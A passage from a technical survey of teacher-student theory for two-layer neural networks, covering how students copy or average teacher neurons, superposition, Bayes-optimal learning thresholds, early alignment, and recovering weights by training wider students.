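where $\kappa>0$ is the advantage of the favored part. Without weight decay, $p$ approaches 1, the advantage fades, and the competing mass shrinks only like $1/t$. Weight decay keeps $p$ slightly below 1, so the competing mass disappears exponentially fast.

For the activation $|z|$, the parts of degree 4 and above account for only 12 percent of the variance of the labels. A student that has found the subspace but not the directions can therefore explain about 88 percent of the variance while most of its neurons point in essentially random directions within the subspace. The next drop in the loss also takes roughly $M$ times as long to arrive.

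The guarantee requires at least $d^3$ student neurons and slightly more than $d^3$ examples, which Zhou and colleagues do not regard as optimal, and a brief change to the step size of some neurons. The number of teacher directions must also lie between roughly $(\log d)^2$ and $(\log d)^3$. If the logarithmic factors in the theorem are taken literally, this range is empty for any input dimension of practical size. A simulation provides better evidence for ordinary networks. It used plain gradient descent with 100 input dimensions, 20 teacher directions, 250 student neurons and 50,000 examples. The loss fell in the predicted order, and the mass moved first into the subspace and then onto the aligned neurons.

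## Students with fewer neurons than the teacher

A student with fewer neurons than the teacher cannot give every teacher direction its own neuron, and it usually cannot match the teacher exactly. Each student neuron can either copy one teacher neuron or point between several and approximate their sum. *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice for Gaussian inputs, $M$ perpendicular teacher neurons with output weights of 1, and a student with $K<M$ neurons that trains both layers. Most of the results use the activation function $\sigma(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. In the best solution the paper identifies, all but one of the student neurons copy a teacher neuron, and the last one averages the remaining teacher neurons.

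### Copies and averages

Suppose first that the student has a single neuron and the teacher has $\ell$. For erf, ReLU and several other common activation functions, Şimşek and colleagues prove that if the gradient is zero and the neuron contributes to the output, it has the same overlap with every teacher direction. For erf, the best single neuron is

$$w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ell-1}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}v_j,\qquad a=\ell.$$

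Its cosine with each teacher direction is $1/\sqrt\ell$. With $\ell=1$ the formula gives $w=v_1$ and $a=1$, an exact copy.

A copy-average configuration divides the teacher neurons into groups and gives each student neuron one group to approximate in this way. For example, three student neurons can cover six teacher neurons in groups of one, one and four:

| Student neuron | Cosines with $v_1,\dots,v_6$ | Length of input weights | Output weight |
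|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.38 | 4 |

The third neuron is 60 degrees from each of its four teacher neurons. Its weight vector is short, so its input stays in the nearly straight middle part of the S-curve, and its large output weight makes up for the small activation.

### Why the gradient is zero

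With erf, every copy-average configuration is a point where the gradient is zero. To see why, split the student's error into one part per group:

$$e_g(x)=a_g\,\sigma(w_g\cdot x)-\sum_{j\in g}\sigma(v_j\cdot x).$$

A student neuron gets no gradient from its own group's error because it is already the best single neuron for that group. The other groups' errors depend on perpendicular input directions, so they are independent of the neuron's activation when the inputs are Gaussian. These errors also average to zero because erf is an odd function. Almost all the remaining gradient terms are therefore zero.

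If another group's error were correlated with $v_l\cdot x$ for a teacher neuron $l$ in that group, the gradient would pull the student neuron toward $v_l$. With erf, this correlation is zero because an averaging neuron with the length and output weight given above reproduces the degree-1 part of its group exactly.

### Why only one neuron averages

The degree-1 part of an erf neuron accounts for $3/\pi$, or 95.5 percent, of its variance. The degree-1 parts of all the teacher neurons add up to a single linear function, which one student neuron can supply. The averaging neuron captures little of the remaining 4.5 percent, which is nonlinear. For a group of four, it reduces this remainder by only about 6 percent.

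The formula of Şimşek and colleagues for the mean squared error on a group of $\ell$ teacher neurons is

$$E(\ell)=\frac{\ell}{3}-\frac{2\ell^2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{2\ell}.$$

For groups of one to four, this gives 0, 0.023, 0.041 and 0.057. Each additional teacher neuron adds less error than the one before, so moving a teacher neuron from a smaller group to a larger one reduces the total. Leaving a teacher neuron out altogether is much worse, since it adds an error of ⅓. The best configuration therefore has $K-1$ copies and one neuron that averages the remaining $M-K+1$ teacher neurons. For three student neurons and six teacher neurons, the possible groupings compare as follows:

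| Group sizes | Variance of the labels left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 4 | 2.8% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.2% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3.5% |

The proof compares copy-average configurations only with each other. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that the best of them is also the best student overall when $K$ is a small enough fraction of $M$.

### Where training ends

To find out which solutions training reaches, they ran gradient flow on the population loss from 20 random starts for each combination of widths. For students with 8, 12 and 16 neurons, the outcome depended mainly on the ratio $K/M$:

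| $K/M$ | Where the runs ended | Solution with the lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | all at the best copy-average configuration | copy-average (the only one found) |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | some at copy-average, some at approximate copies | copy-average |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | all at approximate copies | copy-average |
| Above about 0.75 | all at approximate copies | approximate copies |

In a solution made of approximate copies, each student neuron lies close to a different teacher neuron, and none averages several teacher neurons. Between 0.6 and 0.75, every run ended at this solution even though a better one existed, so training does not reliably find the best use of the neurons.

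The copies are only approximate because the student neurons also have to make up for the missing teacher neurons. Suppose eight student neurons learn nine teacher neurons, and each student neuron is tilted about 7 degrees from its own teacher neuron's direction toward the ninth's. Together they supply the ninth neuron's linear part, which leaves about 0.69 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.77 percent for the best copy-average configuration. The aligned neurons compensated for a reversed ReLU neuron in the same way.

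When the student is much narrower than the teacher, training starts as it did with two ReLU teacher neurons, with all student neurons moving toward the average of the teacher directions. In runs with 64 teacher neurons and two, four or eight student neurons, all but one student neuron later moved to individual teacher directions, and the last ended up at the average of the remaining teacher directions.

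### ReLU students

With ReLU, copy-average configurations are generally not stationary points, because perpendicular ReLU neurons still interact through their positive average outputs. Averaging also produces a larger error with ReLU. By the formula of Şimşek and colleagues, the best single ReLU neuron for six teacher neurons has a mean squared error of 2.34, which is higher than the 2.05 from always predicting the average label. The sum of the six teacher neurons is positive for 98 percent of inputs, but a single ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of all inputs.

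In simulations, the best ReLU solutions nevertheless resembled those for erf:

| Student neurons | Teacher neurons | Best solution found |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | approximate copies |
| 4 | 8 or 16 | close to three copies and one average |
| 12 | 16 or 24 | approximate copies |
| 12 | 32 | close to 11 copies and one average |

With two student neurons, one nearly copied a teacher neuron, and the other was near the average of the remaining teacher neurons but tilted away from the copied one. The evidence for ReLU is weaker than for erf because some ReLU runs did not converge, and the solutions described here are the lowest-loss ones from the runs that did, not typical outcomes.

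### When averaging stops paying

Whether it pays to average depends on the degrees in the activation function's Hermite expansion. A unit-length neuron at the average of $\ell$ perpendicular teacher directions has an overlap of $1/\sqrt\ell$ with each. The degree-$k$ part of its correlation with their sum is therefore proportional to

$$\ell\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt\ell}\Big)^k=\ell^{\,1-k/2},$$

compared with 1 for a copy. For four teacher neurons, this is 2 at degree 1, 1 at degree 2 and 0.25 at degree 4. Averaging is better at degree 1, makes no difference at degree 2 and is worse at higher degrees. This also helps explain why an erf student needs only one averaging neuron: once that neuron has supplied the linear part, the others can reduce the error only at degree 3 and above, where copying is better.

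Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study students with a purely quadratic activation function and teacher neurons of unequal strength. When the strengths fall off quickly enough, a student with $K$ neurons learns the space spanned by the $K$ strongest teacher directions, picking them up in order of strength. Like any quadratic student, it doesn't recover the individual directions. If all $M$ teacher neurons are equally strong, the student's span can be any $K$-dimensional part of the teacher's subspace, and on average it contains $K/M$ of each teacher direction's squared length.

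The theorem of Ren and colleagues also applies to students narrower than the teacher when the activation function is even and starts at degree 4 or higher. Such a student leaves the weaker directions unlearned instead of averaging them. If the $p$-th teacher neuron has an output weight proportional to $1/p$, the loss from the unlearned directions is inversely proportional to the student's width, up to logarithmic factors.

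### Single features and blends in one network

Suppose a student with three erf neurons trains on a teacher with six and reaches the best copy-average configuration. The first two neurons each represent one true feature exactly. The third neuron's direction is a blend of four features and matches none of them. All three neurons lie in the teacher's subspace, but they cover only three of its six dimensions.

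The difference is not visible in the loss, since this student explains 97 percent of the variance. A single averaging neuron would explain 95.6 percent. With 64 teacher neurons, one averaging neuron explains 95.5 percent, and a student with seven copies and one average explains 96.0 percent.

With erf activation, the weights do contain a clue that a neuron is averaging several teacher neurons, because such a neuron has short input weights and an output weight equal to the number of teacher neurons it covers. This clue depends on all teacher neurons having equal output weights. It disappears with ReLU, because one can shift scale between a neuron's input and output weights without changing its contribution to the network's output.

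Retraining from different random weights is a more general test. The student can copy any two of the six teacher neurons, which gives 15 possible pairs. All have the same loss, and by symmetry random starts are equally likely to lead to each. A given teacher direction is therefore copied in a third of runs, while the average of a given four appears in only one run out of 15, so directions that recur often are probably single features. After ten runs, the chance that a given teacher neuron has never been copied is under 2 percent, so several narrow students can together reveal more of the teacher's directions than any one of them could represent.

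Narrow students are common because people use them to compress larger networks. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) found that they can also have lower test error than full-width students when data are limited. For compression, Şimşek and colleagues suggest initializing the student with copies of teacher neurons if it is nearly as wide as the teacher, and with copies plus one average if it is much narrower. They leave open whether this works when the teacher neurons are not perpendicular or not equally strong.

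### How this differs from superposition

Interpretability researchers often use superposition to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that compressed a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. When features were rarely zero, the networks kept the most important ones, gave each its own dimension and dropped the rest. When most features were zero, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

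The simplest case stores two features in one number, $h=x_1-x_2$, and reconstructs them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. The reconstruction is exact whenever at most one feature is active. If both are active, they partly cancel, but sparse features are rarely active together.

The averaging neuron also combines several features, but it does not keep them distinguishable. The student has to output only the sum of the teacher neurons, so it does not have to identify which of the four produced a given activation. Gaussian inputs are also not sparse, so all the teacher neurons are active at once and the student cannot depend on them being active at different times. A closer counterpart in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues is a pair of features that always occur together. If the network has room for only one of them, it represents their average direction and drops the difference.

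Neurons can look mixed without superposition when perpendicular features are rotated away from them, as in a quadratic student. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features instead of by the neurons. A network with superposition may still lack some features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which some features overlap and others are missing.

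Two 2026 papers examine a task in which a student network with 50 ReLU neurons receives 100 sparse inputs and has to output the ReLU of each one. This is equivalent to learning 100 teacher neurons with separate outputs. An earlier version of this network seemed to do better than computing 50 of the functions and ignoring the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup that mixed other inputs into the labels. The advantage vanished when they removed the mixing.

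In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) confirmed that a network trained on the squared error learns half the functions perfectly and does not learn the others. They then trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. It used five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When they moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of a second feature that used the same number, the network's largest output was always the second feature's. The set of active neurons therefore identifies the feature, although a typical neuron's weights have a cosine of only about 0.3 with each feature it serves.

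## Limited data and a teacher with many features

A student can have enough neurons for every teacher direction and still lack the data to find them. Most of the results so far concern the population loss, or teachers with few neurons compared with the number of examples. If the teacher's width $M$ grows in proportion to the input dimension $d$, the teacher has $Md$ input weights. A dataset of similar size may then determine only some of the teacher's directions, and no training method can recover the others from that data.

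### The best possible learner

Theorists study a Bayes-optimal learner to find out what the data determine. It is given the teacher's activation function, the noise level and the distribution that the teacher's weights came from, but not the weights themselves. It computes a distribution called the posterior, which gives every possible set of weights a probability that reflects how well those weights fit the $n$ training examples. The learner predicts with the average output over the posterior, and no other method has a lower expected squared error. If weights drawn at random from the posterior have no overlap with a teacher direction, no algorithm can recover that direction from the same data.

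Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, analyze this learner for Gaussian inputs and noisy labels. They describe the problem's size with two ratios that stay fixed as everything grows:

$$\gamma=\frac{M}{d},\qquad \alpha=\frac{n}{d^2}.$$

For example, $\gamma=0.5$ and $d=150$ give a teacher with 75 neurons and 11,250 input weights. A sample ratio of $\alpha=1$ then means 22,500 examples, or two per weight.

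### Combinations of weights before single directions

When $\alpha$ is small, the learner picks up only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its neurons do not align with any teacher neuron. Alignment begins at a threshold $\alpha_{\text{sp}}$, which depends on the activation function, the noise, the output weights and $\gamma$.

The Hermite expansion explains why. With $d=200$, 100 teacher neurons and 40,000 examples, the degree-1 part of the labels depends on 200 numbers, which the data determine almost perfectly. The degree-2 part depends on a symmetric matrix with 20,100 distinct entries, which the data determine partly. The degree-3 part depends on an array with about 1.35 million distinct entries, far more than there are examples. The learner cannot estimate those entries one by one, but they all follow from the teacher's 20,000 input weights. It can therefore learn the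 parts of degree 3 and above only by aligning its neurons with the teacher's. Until it does, these parts act like extra noise in the labels.

The degree-2 matrix determines the teacher neurons only up to a rotation among themselves, as with a quadratic student, so the learner can improve its predictions below the threshold without recovering any direction. An odd activation function such as tanh has no degree-2 part to learn, so the error stays flat until the threshold and then drops suddenly.

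In a second paper, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior with a simulation that started at the teacher's weights. With ReLU, equal output weights and 40,000 examples in 200 dimensions, the higher-degree overlaps with the teacher fell to zero, because the data contained too little information about single neurons to keep the student near its starting point. In a run with 120,000 examples and output weights of varying size, the overlaps stayed well above zero.

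Almost all neurons align at the same threshold if their output weights are equal, but if the weights differ, the neurons with the largest weights align first. With tanh and output weights of two sizes, one three times the other, the theory and the simulations both showed two separate transitions.

### Aligned solutions that algorithms miss

A practical algorithm may not achieve alignment even when there is enough data for it. Barbier and colleagues compared simulations started at the teacher with simulations started at random and with students trained by Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. A single draw from the posterior has twice the error of the posterior average, so they halved the errors of single networks before comparing them with the theory.

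With ReLU and equal output weights, simulations from random starts stayed at the unaligned solution even where the aligned one was better. Adam's halved error was also close to the unaligned solution's. With tanh and equal output weights, simulations from random starts reached the aligned solution at $d=150$, but Adam ended with more than twice the error of a posterior draw. Where Adam or the simulations found alignment for equal output weights, the time they needed grew exponentially with $d$.

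Unequal output weights seem to help. When these weights were drawn from a Gaussian distribution and data were plentiful, Adam did better than the unaligned solution. Barbier and colleagues consider this evidence inconclusive because they could not test large enough networks.

A network that misses the aligned solution is less accurate. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, compared the optimal learner for a teacher with 75 neurons in 150 dimensions with a network whose hidden weights stayed random. The random network had 33,750 hidden neurons, which gave it about three times as many trainable parameters as the teacher has weights, but its error was higher than the optimal learner's.

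### A signal-to-noise condition for each neuron

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, by Minh-Toan Nguyen and Jean Barbier, gives a separate condition for each teacher neuron. The teacher directions are perpendicular, the squares of the output weights $a_i^*$ add up to 1, and the labels contain noise of variance $\Delta$. The activation function must have no degree-2 part, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

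The derivation singles out one teacher neuron. The learner subtracts its best prediction of all the other neurons from the labels. What remains is the chosen neuron's contribution, the label noise and the error in predicting the other neurons. If that error behaves like Gaussian noise, the problem reduces to learning a single neuron from noisy labels, with signal-to-noise ratio

$$\mathrm{snr}_i=\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{(a_i^*)^2}{\Delta+E},$$

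where $E$ is the learner's prediction error, excluding label noise. Direction $v_i$ is learnable only if $\mathrm{snr}_i$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. The condition is circular, because $E$ depends on which directions the learner has found, so Nguyen and Barbier solve for all the overlaps and $E$ together.

For a given signal-to-noise ratio $s$, the overlap $q$ between the teacher direction and the matching neuron of a posterior draw is the value that maximizes

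$$s\,g(q)+q+\ln(1-q),\qquad g(q)=\sum_k c_k^2\,q^k.$$

Roughly, the first term is the gain from fitting the labels better, and the rest is a penalty that reflects how few directions have a large overlap with any given one. For small $q$ the penalty is about $q^2/2$. If the activation function's lowest degree is 3, the gain grows only like $q^3$, so the penalty exceeds the gain when $q$ is small enough. The best overlap therefore stays at zero until the gain exceeds the penalty at some larger overlap, and then it jumps.

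For the pure degree-3 activation $h_3$, $g(q)=q^3$. Solving the equation gives a threshold signal-to-noise ratio of $s\approx1.46$, where the overlap jumps from 0 to 0.645. At this threshold, a posterior draw is about 50 degrees from the teacher direction, so a direction that has just become learnable is still poorly recovered. Getting within 10 degrees takes $s\approx22$, about 15 times the threshold.

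This behavior depends on the activation's lowest degree. With only one neuron, $|z|$ has a threshold, but the overlap rises from zero without a jump. ReLU has no threshold, because even a small overlap improves the fit at degree 1. With many teacher neurons, a degree-1 part no longer helps the learner find individual directions, because these parts sum to a single vector, which the learner finds and subtracts.

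### Effective width

Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable directions the effective width of the teacher. As an example, take 100 teacher neurons with output weights proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, activation $h_3$ and 200 input dimensions. Their equations give the following numbers of examples:

| Learnable directions | Noise variance 1% of the signal's | Noise variance equal to the signal's |
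|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 52,000 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 200,000 |
| 40 | 23,000 | 780,000 |
| 100 | 68,000 | 4.8 million |

For output weights proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\tfrac12$, the effective width grows like $(n/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until it reaches $M$. Here $\beta=1$, so doubling the effective width should take four times the data. The last column nearly matches this. In the middle column, doubling the width takes only about twice the data, because most of the noise at first comes from the prediction error $E$, which falls as the learner finds more directions.

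At about 5,000 examples in the middle column, when the tenth direction is just becoming learnable, the overlap is 0.998 for the first direction and 0.75 for the ninth. Despite this difference, each recovered direction contributes almost the same amount to the prediction error, about $(\Delta+E)\,d/n$. The learner estimates a stronger neuron's direction more accurately, but an error in that direction affects the prediction more, and these two effects largely cancel. A direction that is not learnable contributes its full strength, $(a_i^*)^2$.

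In the online training that Ren and colleagues studied, networks also learned the strong directions first, but they learned the weak ones with more time. With a fixed dataset, more training cannot recover the weak directions because the data contain too little information about them.

When all output weights are equal, each neuron that aligns lowers $E$, which reduces the noise for the rest and lets them align with less data. With $h_3$ and noise variance a tenth of the signal's, a single neuron on its own would need 1.6 examples per input weight to align. Nguyen and Barbier propose a formula, which they call an educated guess, for choosing between several solutions of their equations. The formula places the joint transition at about 1.3 examples per input weight, where every overlap jumps to about 0.86.

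### Why an Adam-trained student can be too wide

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary students with Adam, on a teacher with 100 tanh neurons in 200 dimensions. The output weights were again proportional to $1/i$ and the noise variance was 0.01. The students had between 10 and 100 neurons, and the results are averages over nine runs.

With 40,000 examples, or two per input weight of the teacher, a narrower student had a lower test error than a student with all 100 neurons. At a fixed number of examples, the test error fell as the student became wider, up to a critical width, and then rose. Below the critical width, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width, as the theory predicts for a student that learns one direction per neuron, starting with the strongest.

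Students that are too wide do worse because the teacher directions they cannot learn still affect the labels. According to the theory, the data look as if they came from a smaller teacher with only the learnable neurons, plus stronger label noise. In the $h_3$ example with ten learnable directions, the other 90 neurons add a variance of about 0.052, five times that of the label noise itself. If a student has spare neurons, the spare neurons fit this apparent noise. They are active but match no teacher direction, and they would probably point elsewhere after training on a fresh dataset.

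As the amount of data $n$ grew, the error of students near the effective width fell as predicted, roughly like $1/\sqrt n$ while new directions were still becoming learnable and roughly like $1/n$ afterwards. Even with the most data, Adam missed about 5 percent of the directions, all of them weak. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether this reflects a limit on efficient algorithms or the training settings they used.

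These students did much better than those Barbier and colleagues trained on equal output weights, which supports the idea that a range of strengths makes alignment easier to find. Nguyen and Barbier rescaled the neurons to a fixed length after every pass through the data and trained the output weights, both of which may also have helped. When they fixed the output weights at the teacher's values, students got stuck more often.

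### How far to trust the theory

None of these thresholds has been fully proved. Nguyen and Barbier assume that the errors of the other neurons behave like Gaussian noise and that each student neuron overlaps appreciably with only one teacher neuron. They prove the second assumption only for equal output weights. Barbier and colleagues use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers without a proof, and they do not expect their formulas to be exact.

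The simulations agree well with the predicted overlaps and errors, but in many of them Nguyen and Barbier initialized the neurons predicted to be learnable at the teacher's weights and the rest at random. This tests whether the predicted solution is stable and has the right error. It does not test the effective width itself or show that a student starting from random weights would reach that solution. The Adam experiments are the only evidence on whether it would, and they cover a narrow range of teachers.

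The theory also extends to deeper teachers. Barbier and colleagues find that alignment starts in the first hidden layer and spreads to later ones as data increase, and that deeper targets are harder to learn. For teachers with two hidden layers and an activation function with no components below degree 3, Nguyen and Barbier find that the learner recovers nothing until the number of examples is on the order of the number of first-layer weights. The first layer and the strongest neurons of the second then align together in a single jump. Neither layer can align alone, because the second receives its inputs through the first, and the labels depend on the first only through the second.

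### Early alignment on a finite dataset

On a finite dataset, gradient descent finds a solution without comparing all possible teachers, and that solution depends heavily on the first stage of training, when the weights are still tiny. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly described this stage in 2018 with heuristic arguments, and Boursier and Flammarion later proved a precise version, called early alignment.

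As with the linear target, the student's errors at this stage are nearly equal to the labels $y_k$, so the input weights of neuron $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt}\approx a_j\,D(w_j),\qquad D(w)=\frac1n\sum_{k:\ w\cdot x_k>0}y_k\,x_k.$$

The sum includes only the examples that activate the neuron. A neuron turns toward $D(w_j)$ if its output weight is positive and away from it if the weight is negative. As the neuron turns, different examples may activate it, which changes $D$. It stops turning when it points along $D(w_j)$ or exactly opposite to it.

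Since $D(w)$ depends only on which examples are active, it takes a limited number of values, and few of them are resting directions. Boursier and Flammarion prove that neurons come close to such directions while still small. The exceptions are neurons that no example activates, which never move, and a small fraction that start pointing almost the wrong way and turn very slowly. The theorem covers any number of neurons, but it assumes the function $w\cdot D(w)$ has no saddle points on the unit sphere.

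With unlimited data, $D(w)$ becomes an average over the input distribution. For a linear target, the resting directions are then the two teacher directions $v$ and $-v$. For two ReLU teacher neurons with equal output weights, small student neurons align with the bisector of the two teacher directions. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) proves that the resting directions on a finite dataset are close to those for unlimited data once $n$ is larger than about $d\log d$.

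With fewer examples than dimensions, the number of resting directions can be enormous, on the order of $2^n$ if all the inputs are perpendicular to each other. The neurons then end the early stage in many directions that depend on the particular training examples. With more data, the neurons gather in a few directions that depend on the target, though these need not be the individual teacher directions, as the bisector example shows.

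### Three examples that no student learns to fit

Early alignment can leave a student with too few distinct directions to fit even a tiny dataset. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of datasets with three examples in two dimensions. One member of the family is:

| Input | Label | Output of the trained student |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.9, 1) | 1 | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| (0.9, 1) | 1 | 0.7 |

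The second coordinate is always 1, so it acts as a bias. The labels form a V shape along the first coordinate. Two ReLU neurons with output weights of 1 and input weights of about $(1.06, 0.05)$ and $(-1.06, 0.05)$ fit all three examples exactly. One can think of these two neurons as the teacher.

A neuron that responds to all three examples has $D=(0,0.7)$, which points straight up. A neuron pointing straight up also responds to all three examples, so this is a resting direction. A neuron that responds only to the first two examples moves toward $(-0.30,0.37)$, but a neuron pointing that way would respond to the third example too, so it keeps turning until it also points straight up. Every neuron with a positive output weight ends up pointing straight up unless it initially responded to none of the examples. Neurons with negative output weights shrink.

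The positive neurons then grow together as if they were one neuron, until they reach the best linear fit. For these three examples, that fit is the constant 0.7, the average label. At that point the student explains none of the variance in the labels, and all its important neurons are 87 degrees from the nearest teacher direction.

Training stops here because every neuron that could have reduced the error, by being positive and responding to only one side of the V, has turned away. A small negative neuron would increase the error if it responded to only some of the three examples. If it responded to all three, then to first order it would not reduce the error. Adding neurons does not help, because the theorem holds at every width, including the infinite-width limit, as long as the initial weights are below a fixed scale. In an experiment on a similar dataset, the neurons had aligned by step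 3,000, and the student was still at the linear fit after two million steps.

Bach and Chizat's guarantee for infinitely wide students does not apply here, because it requires neurons in every direction throughout training. With a smooth activation function, or with ReLU and unlimited data, training preserves this coverage. With ReLU and finitely many examples, $D(w)$ jumps whenever a neuron starts or stops responding to an example, and training can leave whole ranges of directions without neurons.

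The theorem also requires each neuron's output weight to be at least as large as the length of its input weights, which prevents output weights from changing sign. Without this condition, some output weights change sign early in training, and the student can fit the three examples. On another dataset, however, Boursier and Flammarion trained a student without the condition, and it still ended with a function equivalent to five neurons when fitting the data required eight. They suggest that initial weights of intermediate size may work best in practice, because very large weights lead to the lazy regime.

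### When not fitting the data is an advantage

A perfect fit is undesirable when labels are noisy, because a student that reproduces every training label has also learned the noise. Boursier and Flammarion show that early alignment can prevent such a fit.

Boursier and Flammarion study a restricted regression problem with a linear target and noisy labels, where the student starts from small weights and trains by gradient flow. They prove that if $n$ is larger than about $d^3\log d$, the student ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever its width. It does not go on to fit the noise, even if it has enough neurons to fit every label. They call the number of examples at which this begins the optimization threshold. Below this threshold, an overparameterized student can still reach zero training loss, but its predictions on new inputs are worse.

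The mechanism is the same as with the three examples. After early alignment, the neurons form a few clusters, so even a very wide student behaves like a narrow one. In the experiments, these clusters mostly stayed together until the end of training. Two clusters are enough to represent a linear function but not to fit thousands of random deviations from it.

Ignoring constants, the threshold of $d^3\log d$ rises from about 2,300 for ten dimensions to 4.6 million for 100. Tsikouras and colleagues used datasets of only 2,000 examples, which may explain why the neurons in their networks drifted up to 25 degrees from the teacher directions during long training on noisy labels. The two experiments also differ in other respects, such as the use of single-example steps.

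Above the threshold, the least-squares solution points almost exactly along the teacher direction. It is typically about 4 degrees off with ten dimensions, 2,300 examples and noise as large as the signal. So for a linear target, the student that does not fit the training labels has the more accurate direction. No comparable theorem covers teachers with several ReLU neurons. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that small teachers also have few resting directions, but a student whose neurons stayed clustered along those directions could miss teacher directions along with the noise.

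## Recovering a network's weights by training wider copies of it

In the cases so far, the experimenters chose the teacher's directions, but the teacher can also be an ordinary network trained by gradient descent. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) propose a way to recover such a network's weights from its outputs alone. They train several wider students to imitate the teacher, then keep the weight vectors that recur across students. The method recovered 118 of 150 small synthetic teachers. For larger networks trained on images, the recovered directions were typically within 10 degrees of the true ones, and often within two.

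### Why the students are wider

If a student network is as wide as its teacher and fits it perfectly, its weights generally match the teacher's, so one successful run is enough to recover them, but such a run is hard to get. For a teacher with four neurons and 16 inputs, Martinelli and colleagues trained 1,024 students of the same width, and only two fitted it perfectly. They then used the same amount of compute to train 128 students eight times as wide, and 72 succeeded.

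With wider students, one also doesn't need to know the teacher's width. One can try larger and larger students in short training runs until the loss gets close to zero. But a wide student has more neurons than it needs, so one has to work out which ones correspond to the teacher's.

### What a perfect student can contain

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a wider student with zero population loss contains only two types of neurons. Duplicates share a teacher neuron's input weights, and their output weights add up to that neuron's output weight. Zero-type neurons add nothing to the student's output, either because their output weights are zero or because neurons with the same input weights cancel each other. The proof requires inputs that cover the whole space and a smooth activation function with no symmetry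 around zero. In a test with a four-neuron teacher, all 500 neurons from 50 students with 10 neurons each belonged to one of the two types.

Martinelli and colleagues extend the catalogue because common activation functions have symmetries and real networks have biases. The examples below use ReLU and the teacher neuron $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z=x_1+2x_2$, so its input weights are $(1,2)$.

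| Type | Example of student neurons | What they compute together |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | two with input weights (1, 2), output weights 1 and 2 | $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ |
| Zero | two with input weights (4, −1), output weights 5 and −5 | 0 |
| Constant | one with input weights (0, 0), bias 2, output weight 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear | (4, −1) with output weight 1, and (−4, 1) with output weight −1 | $4x_1-x_2$ |
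| Linear duplicate | (1, 2) with output weight 2, and (−1, −2) with output weight 1 | $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z$ |
| Off-bound | (1, 0) with bias 5 and output weight 1, for inputs that never go below −5 | $x_1+5$ |

Other parts of the student must compensate for the last four types. The student's output bias can absorb a constant, and linear groups can correct each other. For example, if a student contains the linear duplicate in the table, two linear groups along the coordinate axes could supply the missing $z$. The 60-degree student of the linear target consists entirely of linear groups.

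Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that Martinelli and colleagues do not prove that the extended catalogue is complete. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) has since classified all the symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Apart from reordering, rescaling, merging and removing neurons, the only source of redundancy is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$.

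### When sign and length stay open

Even a perfect student may not reveal everything about a teacher neuron's input weights. What stays open depends on the activation function:

| Activation function | Change that the rest of the student can compensate for | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| softplus(z) + sigmoid(4z), Mish, SELU | none | nothing |
| tanh, sigmoid | reversing the input and output weights | sign |
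| softplus, GELU, SiLU | reversing the input weights | sign |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | reversing the input weights, or moving scale between layers | sign and length |

Flipping the signs of a tanh neuron's input and output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. With sigmoid, the same change adds a constant. With softplus or ReLU, flipping the signs of only the input weights adds a linear function, which other neurons have to cancel.

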